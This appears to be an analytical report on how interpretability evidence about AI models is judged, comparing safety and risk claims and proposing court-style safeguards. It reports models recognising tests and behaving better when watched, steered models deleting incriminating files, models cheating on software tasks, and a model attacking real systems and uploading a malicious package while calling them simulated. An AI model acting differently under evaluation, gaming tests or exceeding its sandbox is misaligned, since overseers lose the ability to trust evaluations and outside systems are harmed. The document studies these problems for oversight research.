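Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described tests of its models' activations since 2025 in system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models. Hua, an outside researcher who has criticised some of these tests, guessed in 2025 that Anthropic did more alignment testing (checking whether a model behaves as its developer intends) than all other AI companies combined. Some of Anthropic's findings support claims of safety and others claims of risk, so we can compare how the company and its critics treat the two.

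### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved better in safety tests than earlier Claude models, but it often remarked that someone was testing it. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. According to the system card, Anthropic checked for this by examining the model's activations, in what it believes was the first such audit of a leading language model before release.

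The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that splits the model's activations into a very large number of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They infer a feature's meaning largely from the passages that activate it. Features for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were more active on test scenarios in the final version of the model than in an early one.

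A feature can be active without affecting what the model does. To test whether each feature had an effect, the researchers weakened it while the model was running, a technique called steering. They replaced the activation *x* with *x* − *αv*, where *v* is the direction that represents the feature and *α* sets the strength. Of the 14 directions they tried, ten came from features and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one in which a scenario was described as fictional and one in which it was described as real.

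They then gave the model 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, it mentioned the test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering along any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. It misbehaved in at most 5% of scenarios with most directions, and in 8–9% with the most effective.

Steering might have made the model misbehave just by disrupting it, so Anthropic also steered with ten random features, and the model never misbehaved. This is a good control for the ten chosen features, because Anthropic used both sets at the same strength. It is a weaker control for the four prompt-based directions, whose strength varied. Anthropic's most striking example, in which the steered model deleted incriminating files, came from one of those four.

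Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement. At its worst, the steered model misbehaved in 9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scenarios, but with only 100 scenarios those rates are too close to tell apart. A test of whether models would sabotage research supports the conclusion better, because steering raised misbehaviour to only a few percent, while the older model's rate was over 40%.

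The features were much less useful as detectors. They only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model would contain misbehaviour. Anthropic also reported finding no growth in features related to deception or secrecy, though it called these experiments "far from airtight". It didn't report how often the same search would succeed on a model known to deceive, so an overseer can't tell how reassuring the result is.

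Outsiders largely accepted the safety claim. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, agreed that recognising tests was not the main cause of the better scores, partly because the model also improved where it could not have known it was being tested. Hua pointed to a different weakness, that Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic dropped that training for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, and according to Hua, steering then had little effect on misbehaviour.

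Hua also wanted Anthropic to steer the model more strongly, until it never mentioned being in a test. A commenter replied that a model might stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. Outsiders could not settle this without access to the model's activations. Hua and colleagues had trained other models to behave differently in tests and in use, then steered them to behave during tests as they would in use. That supports the method but doesn't confirm the results for Sonnet 4.5.

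### Sparse autoencoders after a negative result

Six months before that audit, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar material. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods it tried in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its work on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

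The two companies' findings don't contradict each other. DeepMind tested the features as detectors and found them weak, and Anthropic's features were weak detectors too. Anthropic's stronger evidence came from steering. An overseer who rejected the technique outright after DeepMind's results would have ignored a fairly good experiment. Accepting it because of the steering, however, might have meant trusting a poor detector.

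### An outside review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic reported on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work and so contribute to a catastrophe. The company claimed that its tests, including interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. In the contents of its wider risk report that month, Anthropic labelled the interpretability investigations "exploratory".

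METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed a pilot report of this kind in 2025. Anthropic (2025) said its safety policy did not yet depend on that report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the tests of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden them.

METR had two main reasons for doubt. The model could probably recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The model had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's tests missed. METR found 19 runs in which it cheated on software tasks, against five for its predecessor, although the two counts came from different procedures. The reviewers added that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour would count against its claim, which is relevant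 to the first *Daubert* factor, whether a theory can be proved wrong.

Even so, METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who report before a release don't have that evidence.

The review also describes a survey that Anthropic used to argue that the model could not replace a junior researcher. According to Anthropic, none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months, even with better supporting software. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them.

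METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on respondents. A simpler problem arises if Anthropic didn't question the other 11 in the same way. Suppose one answer in five is a mistake that a follow-up would correct. Checking only the five alarming answers would remove one of them on average and leave about two mistaken reassuring answers. The survey wasn't about interpretability, but it is the clearest example in these documents of how an uneven standard could arise unintentionally.

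METR's independence was limited. Its staff read an unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions, but they listed no activations among their evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones, though it advises readers to rely on its review of the original version. But when METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic argument, about AI that automates research, it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

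Anthropic tried steering Opus 4.6 away from recognising tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, according to company passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model might be easier to misuse in ordinary use than in tests, or that wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots misuse anywhere, in which case the protection would remain in ordinary use. It shouldn't be very hard to test which explanation is right, as thezvi points out.

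### What the model believed while it attacked real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

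Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from Claude's statements about them.

The assessment used two interpretability tools. One, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true, and Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up. The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular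 word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

How much the 44 actions matter depends on how often the autoencoder wrongly describes surroundings as real when the model takes them for a simulation. If it does so 5% of the time, about 12 of the 234 actions would show the signal by chance, and 44 would be strong evidence of hidden doubt. If it does so 19% of the time, the 44 actions would be no evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic does not report this error rate with the finding.

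The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether it was causing real harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied harm (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic suggested that a phrase such as "building a justification" might simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic tried a control with a second, unreleased model. The autoencoder found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But there were only 15 answers to that question in which the model did not carry on. If the comparison used only those 15, it would find no sign about half the time, even if rationalisation were equally common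 in both groups.

Anthropic called the internal evidence about Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and did not base its main conclusions on it. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. When researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the share of responses at one key moment in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about as often as before.

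An overseer who excluded both interpretability tools would still have good reason to call the behaviour reckless. Anthropic is in a similar position to a prosecutor who still has witnesses after the court excludes a bullet comparison.

Interpretability also seems to have had little influence on Anthropic's overall risk rating. Before publishing this analysis, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

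Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) kept the rating at "low". The company added tests based on the incidents and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report.

### The case against research on scheming

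Outside researchers lack activations from the leading models, so they draw most of their evidence of deception from what the models write and do. They often call this behaviour scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that this research is not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way.

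"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". But nobody had measured how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

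Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in work on scheming:

- Researchers rely on memorable anecdotes, such as GPT-4 persuading a worker to solve an online puzzle by pretending to be blind. A researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had done the web browsing for the model.
- Many studies lack a useful control. In one, models gave wrong answers about dangerous subjects after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.
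- Researchers seldom say in advance what would count as scheming. A model with two conflicting instructions may waver whether they concern its own shutdown or a choice of dessert.
- Papers describe models as "pretending" or "knowing" without enough evidence for those words.

One reply is that a single clear example can prove that something is possible, however rare. A study of simulated insider trading presented its result this way. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such examples can be useful, but object when others cite them as evidence of how models usually behave. They also acknowledge that the field is good at sharing code and data, and that some studies have controls. They accept, for example, the claim that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

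Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5, published two months later, addresses part of the criticism. Summerfield and colleagues had objected that a model may distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations without knowing that it is being tested, just as an image classifier can recognise indoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Steering changed how the model behaved in its own situation, and steering random features did not have the same effect. The result still doesn't show that the model "knew" anything, because weakening a feature for fake content could change its behaviour for other reasons.

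Safety claims should face the same four criticisms. The Sonnet 4.5 audit does fairly well, since it reports numbers and has a control, although Anthropic admits that it doesn't understand the mechanism. The first account of the cybersecurity incidents does badly, because Anthropic took a few models' statements as evidence of their beliefs and had not yet tested any other explanation.

### Awareness of tests in the newest models

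In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Five months later, it reported that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

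To produce these numbers, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Transcripts scoring 6 or more count towards the total. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure such a change from outside. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. In one scenario that offered a chance to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cheating fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

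This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, though peralice calls it very tentative. It covers a single scenario, and the added sentence might have worked as a hint to be careful. It also tests behaviour, so it can't confirm what Anthropic's tools found inside the model.

If the effect did apply more widely, it would matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use, and recognising a test reduces this by the same proportion as in peralice's scenario, to about 2%. If it recognises 43% of tests, the measured rate will be

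0.57 × 10% + 0.43 × 2% ≈ 6.6%.

The tests would then miss about a third of the problem, but they would miss none of it if recognising a test made no difference to behaviour. That is why cheema wants to know how much recognition changes behaviour, and not only the 43%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of both models on 9 November. The two critiques appeared within three days.

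### The cases side by side

| Claim | Method | Error rate | Causal check | Outside repetition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety:** Anthropic says recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement | Sparse autoencoder features and pairs of prompts | None for unspoken awareness; features predict behaviour weakly | Steering, with random features as a control | Not on this model; Hua steered others | Anthropic released the model |
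| **Safety:** Anthropic says Opus 4.6 has no detected dangerous goals and very probably couldn't hide them | Behavioural tests, with exploratory interpretability work | No stated limit on how much misbehaviour would refute the claim | Steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse | METR reviewed the argument but lists no activations | The model stayed in public use |
| **Risk:** Anthropic says Mythos 5's statements may not have matched its internal state | Natural language autoencoder and template lens | No false positive rate given with the finding | Edited transcripts, but no reported steering | METR agreed to investigate | Anthropic added tests before release |
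| **Risk:** Anthropic says awareness of tests shaped choices in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts | Investigator with interpretability tools, and a judge | Prevalence unclear, according to cheema | Little or no estimate of the effect, according to cheema | peralice tested behaviour only | Anthropic released the model |
| **Risk:** various researchers say that models scheme | Models' actions and written reasoning | Often no baseline | Controls often missing, according to Summerfield and colleagues | Shared code makes many tests repeatable | Wide press coverage |

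Five hand-picked cases, four of them from one company, cannot establish a rate of bias. The safety claims and the risk claims also cannot be compared fairly, because they concern different models and mostly rely on different tools.

Models' written reasoning comes closest to being a method that is accepted as evidence of safety but disputed as evidence of danger. When Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was a simulation, Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, which made the incident look less serious. Researchers who study scheming tend to believe a model when it writes that it intends to deceive, but Summerfield and colleagues dispute that reading. Different people made these judgements, and Anthropic corrected its own, so this is not evidence that anyone knowingly held the two sides to different standards. Written reasoning is also part of a model's output and not interpretability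 evidence in the strict sense.

Anthropic has treated its internal evidence more evenly than one would expect from the comparison with prosecutors. It offered innocent explanations for worrying results from both Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 without fully testing either. But it also reported the result for the most damaging of the 14 steering directions for Sonnet 4.5, although an average would have looked better, and warned that its failure to find deception was not conclusive.

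The safety claim about Sonnet 4.5 also has the best causal evidence of the five, so an overseer could reasonably trust it more than the finding about Mythos 5's hidden doubts. The overseer should put much less trust in the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals, which METR did not accept and which, like the Mythos 5 finding, has no measured error rate.

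## Ways to detect and prevent an uneven standard

People who know a result can look harder for mistakes when it is unwelcome, even if they don't intend to be unfair. This may have happened in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. One remedy is to have reviewers judge a method before they learn the result.

### Judging the method before the result

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a paper about an experiment he had invented. Behaviourists often recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, while critics argued that children lose interest once the rewards stop. In the paper, preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and researchers checked weeks later whether the children still chose to play with the puzzles.

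All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some then saw results that favoured rewards, and others saw the same results with two of the groups swapped, so that the data counted against rewards. Reviewers rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when they liked the results, and 2.4 when they didn't.

The paper also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who saw favourable results noticed, compared with 71% of those who saw unfavourable ones.

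These groups had only 12 and 14 reviewers, and the gap in methods scores was barely statistically significant, but a larger trial found a similar bias. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper, identical except for whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower. The size of this bias is uncertain, because Discover describes another experiment with dummy submissions and notes that earlier ones had generally found larger effects.

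Another group of Mahoney's reviewers saw no results. Their recommendations averaged 3.4, close to the 3.2 from reviewers who saw favourable results and well above the 1.8 from those who saw unfavourable ones. Hiding the result may therefore make reviewers generous to everyone instead of careful. It also can't make them consistent. Mahoney's reviewers expected to agree closely about the methods, but their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

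A developer or critic submitting interpretability evidence would first send the overseer a description of the probe, its test material and its error rates. Reviewers would record whether they considered the method reliable before seeing the probe's results on the disputed model. This would add little more than a short delay.

Several of Mahoney's reviewers complained that they couldn't properly assess a paper without its results. Their complaint was reasonable, because results sometimes reveal a broken method. If a probe flags every answer a model gives, including simple sums, reviewers should suspect the probe. They should therefore be free to change their verdict after seeing the reading, provided they keep the first verdict on record and explain the change. If they mostly change their verdicts after alarming readings, the overseer has a reason to look for an uneven standard.

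### Hiding who is paying

Knowing who hired them can affect experts too. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous several sex offenders were, using the same case files. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and pretended to represent either the prosecution or the defence.

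On the psychopathy checklist, one of the two scales, the experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Normal variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

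Lawyers also choose experts who already lean their way, so we can't tell from real cases whether being hired changes anyone's opinion. Random assignment rules out this selection effect, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. Not every expert showed bias toward the side that retained them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, but those who did were probably unaware of it. Experts in public jobs told the researchers that private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts said the same of younger ones.

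Asking experts to be more balanced doesn't seem to help much. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them which side had hired them. Half had to fill in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. Both groups rated the child's credibility about equally, whichever side had hired them, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against it. The grid made no significant difference. The sample may have been too small to reveal a small benefit, but two earlier teams also had almost no success when they prompted people to consider the other side.

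Withholding the information is therefore better than warning people about it. An overseer could hire analysts to score a model's transcripts or activations without telling them whether a developer or a critic had asked for the work. The overseer could also mix in material from older models, so that the analysts wouldn't know which scores mattered for a release. This blinding would be hard to keep up at the final review of a closed model, because reviewers will guess that any evidence from its activations came from the developer.

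### Setting the required error rates in advance

An overseer who sees a probe's reading before deciding how good the probe must be can always find a reason to accept or reject it. Announcing the requirement first prevents this.

The evidence that it works is indirect. The experts in Murrie's study also used the Static-99, a more standardised scale than the psychopathy checklist. The prosecution's experts still tended to score higher, but comparably large gaps appeared in only 18% to 20% of pairs. Stricter scoring rules seem to reduce bias, though they don't remove it.

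A requirement needs to specify a sample size as well as an error rate. Suppose the overseer wants 95% confidence that a probe misses no more than 5% of deceptive answers. If the probe missed 5%, the chance that it would catch 59 deceptive answers in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a probe that catches all 59 passes. To show that it misses no more than 1%, it would have to catch 299 in a row. Collecting these answers is the hard part, because researchers need to know that each one is deceptive and need examples that resemble the deception they are worried about.

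The overseer should keep the test answers secret until the developer or critic has submitted a finished probe. Otherwise they could adjust the probe until it passed. The required rates can differ between safety claims and risk claims, as long as the overseer states in advance how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

Strict requirements could also suppress early warnings. An outsider who notices something alarming may have only a dozen transcripts and no way to measure an error rate, especially if the developer controls the model. Nobody should ban a model on that evidence, but it can justify an investigation. If one warning in 20 is right, and missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as conducting an investigation, then ignoring all 20 warnings is five times as bad as investigating them all. An early reassuring result could likewise justify more testing, though not a release.

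### Paying someone to object

These measures help only if someone looks for flaws in a claim. An overseer could pay a challenger to do this and require the developer to provide access to the model. The challenger would run probes and record activations on the developer's computers, without taking away the weights. They would need permission to publish their findings after a security check, without automatic fines like the one Cybergenetics proposed.

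Evidence from the courts is mixed on whether having a challenger would work. Research scientists who testified for the defence may have made judges more willing to limit firearms evidence, but judges seldom acted on the challenges in the wrongful conviction cases. A challenger can help only if the overseer is willing to consider the challenge seriously.

Challengers may also have their own interests. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most would take a capital case from either side, but 18 would work only for the defence, and they tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. None would work only for the prosecution. People who volunteer to challenge AI companies could be similarly unrepresentative, and Murrie's experiment suggests that even a neutral person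 may start to favour the side that pays.

The overseer can reduce this problem by assigning challengers to cases instead of letting them choose, and by paying them the same fee whatever they find. Challengers should examine risk claims as well as safety claims, because funding objections only to developers' evidence could bias the standard against developers.

### Neutral experts, and why judges seldom appoint them

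Another option is for the judge to appoint an expert who works for neither side. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has long allowed this, but federal judges rarely do it. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed every active federal trial judge. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 (20%) had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and about half of those had done so just once.

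Few judges opposed the idea. Of those who answered the question, 87% said that such experts could be helpful in some cases. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why they were so rare:

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| The parties should present the evidence | 39 |
| Neutral experts are hard to find | 14 |
| Somebody has to pay | 14 |
| Judges realise too late that they need one | 13 |
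| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

Nearly two decades later, *Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts* (Jurs, 2012) found much the same among 118 state judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota. Only 22% had appointed an expert, and 77% thought judges held back for fear of interfering with the adversarial system. Jurs had not listed cost as a possible answer, but 17 judges wrote it in.

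Cecil and Willging describe a case in which opponents of a new school for disabled children said that it would stand on an earthquake fault. The defendants had refused to allow testing that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their claim, but thought this unfair and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and construction went ahead. An AI overseer with the power to order tests could do the same when a developer criticises a risk claim for lacking evidence that only the developer can supply.

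Most of the judges' reasons for hesitating apply less to AI oversight. An overseer isn't a referee between two parties, can expect to need technical help every time, and could charge developers a standard fee. Finding neutral experts would be harder, because many interpretability researchers work, have worked, or hope to work for AI companies.

A neutral expert can also have too much influence. Judges told Cecil and Willging that these experts strongly affected the outcome, and one said to appoint an expert "is to decide the case". If that expert is wrong, there may be nobody left to point it out. Two or three experts working separately would be safer than one, and both the AI developer and its critics should be able to question them.

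### Standing regulators

A regulator can follow a laboratory for years, unlike an expert whom a judge appoints for one case. The Texas Forensic Science Commission has nine members appointed by the governor: seven scientists or doctors, one prosecutor and one criminal defence lawyer. It must investigate any allegation of negligence or misconduct that would substantially affect a crime laboratory's results.

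Laboratories also report their own problems. The commission's public list, *Commission Investigative Reports*, includes a 2025 report on a complaint about blood alcohol testing at a state laboratory in Houston, and another on a problem with seized drugs that Harris County's laboratory disclosed. Such a report can help a defendant even if their overworked lawyer didn't discover the problem. But the number of reports doesn't show whether laboratories are improving, because a better regulator would also uncover more mistakes.

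England and Wales have given forensic science a legal code of practice. The Forensic Science Regulator gained the power to issue compliance notices in October 2023. The regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* requires anyone whose work the code covers to state in every report whether they have complied with it. This makes the person who knows about a weakness responsible for revealing it, so the other side doesn't have to find it.

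An AI regulator could require a similar declaration with every piece of interpretability evidence. It would state:

- how often the method misses what it looks for and how often it raises a false alarm, or that nobody has measured this;
- whether those figures come from the model in dispute;
- how many other probes the researchers tried;
- who paid for the work.

Critics would have to complete it too, but could write "no access" where that was the reason for a gap.

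Such a code is hard to keep up to date. The second version of the English code dropped the compliance requirement for some activities because there wasn't yet a suitable way to regulate them (Forensic Science Regulator, 2025). *Regulator's Notification* (2026) then changed the accreditation requirement for crime scene examination. Interpretability methods change much faster than crime scene work, so a detailed code would soon be out of date. Rules about what people must disclose should last longer than rules about which probes they may use.

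### Retesting old methods

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 set no deadline for retesting methods that courts had long admitted. An overseer can avoid this problem by letting each approval expire after a fixed period or whenever the developer changes the model.

Retesting exposed several false signs of arson, and retesting a probe can take relatively little effort if the overseer only wants to catch a serious decline in accuracy. Suppose a probe missed 10% of deceptive answers on last year's model and misses 30% on this year's. In a test on 100 deceptive answers, it would miss about 30 instead of 10, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

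The main drawback is the work of making new test answers for every model. To limit this work, the overseer could retest only the methods that somebody currently relies on, and apply the same expiry date whether a method supports a safety claim or a risk claim.

### An audit with matched reports

Preventive measures may fail, so an overseer also needs to check whether its reviewers are even-handed. It could borrow Mahoney's design and give each reviewer one report on a probe. Half of the reports would conclude that a model was safe and half that it was dangerous, but all would describe the same method, tests and error rates.

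The probe in these reports must support both conclusions equally well, because otherwise reviewers would have a good reason to prefer one. A probe that misses 10% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones meets this requirement. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by nine, and the absence of one divides them by nine. The overseer should ask only whether the method is reliable enough to count as evidence. If it asked whether to release the model, reviewers might justifiably give different answers, because one mistake would do more harm than the other.

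Suppose that reviewers would in the long run accept 90% of the "safe" reports and 65% of the "dangerous" ones. The number of reports needed in each group is

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.775 × 0.225) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.25² ≈ 43,

where 0.775 is the average of the two acceptance rates and 0.25 is the gap between them. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a gap where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting this gap. With 14 reports in each group, about as many as Mahoney had, the audit would detect it only about a third of the time. A smaller gap, between 90% and 80%, would take 199 reports in each group.

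The calculation assumes every report goes to a different reviewer, and 86 qualified reviewers may be hard to find. Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but settled for fewer after 78 volunteers failed basic questions about the subject. Several overseers might have to run an audit together.

The organisers could learn more from almost the same number of reviewers by also varying the supposed author. With 22 reports for each combination of conclusion (safe or dangerous) and supposed author (developer or critic), 88 reviewers would provide two comparisons of 44 against 44. One would test whether reviewers favoured a conclusion, and the other whether they favoured a source. The organisers could also put a mistake in every report, as Mahoney did by accident, and count how often reviewers noticed it.

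The reports used in an audit should contain evidence of middling quality. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier research in which experts favoured their own side mainly in ambiguous cases, so an audit with obvious answers could miss a bias.

Audits of this kind involve deception, which some people resent. Of the 57 reviewers who answered Mahoney's follow-up questions, 13 reacted badly, mostly because he had misled them. An overseer could warn reviewers when they join that some reports will be tests, without saying which. It would also have to keep invented reports of dangerous models from reaching the press or delaying a real release.

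### A public log of every submission

An audit shows how reviewers treat the reports they receive, but not which real claims go unchallenged. To find those, an overseer needs a log of every claim submitted, with the method, the error rates, any objection, the decision and the reasons. Courts have no such record for expert evidence, so the figures omit many unchallenged experts.

A log would also avoid the selection problem in counts of appeals, because a claim would enter it when somebody submitted it, before anyone knew who would win. In this invented log, the overseer rejects half of the claims that anyone challenges and accepts all the rest:

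| | Safety claims | Risk claims |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 200 | 40 |
| Challenged | 20 | 36 |
| Rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Rejected, as a share of those challenged | 50% | 50% |
| Rejected, as a share of all submitted | 5% | 45% |

The full log shows that risk claims fail nine times as often as safety claims, entirely because people object to them more often. A researcher who saw only the disputed claims would miss this difference and conclude that the overseer treated both sides alike. With the full log, the overseer would know to fund more challenges to safety claims, since retraining its reviewers would not reduce the difference.

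People could still submit only their successes to the log, so researchers should register each test before they run it. If a developer registers ten probes and reports on one, anyone can ask about the other nine.

Companies will object that a public log reveals their secrets, and some details could help people train a model to evade a probe. The overseer could immediately publish that a claim was made and withhold its technical details for a fixed period. Even a complete log can't show whether the rejected claims deserved rejection, since critics' evidence might be worse. Matched reports can test whether this explains the rejections, because their quality is the same on both sides.
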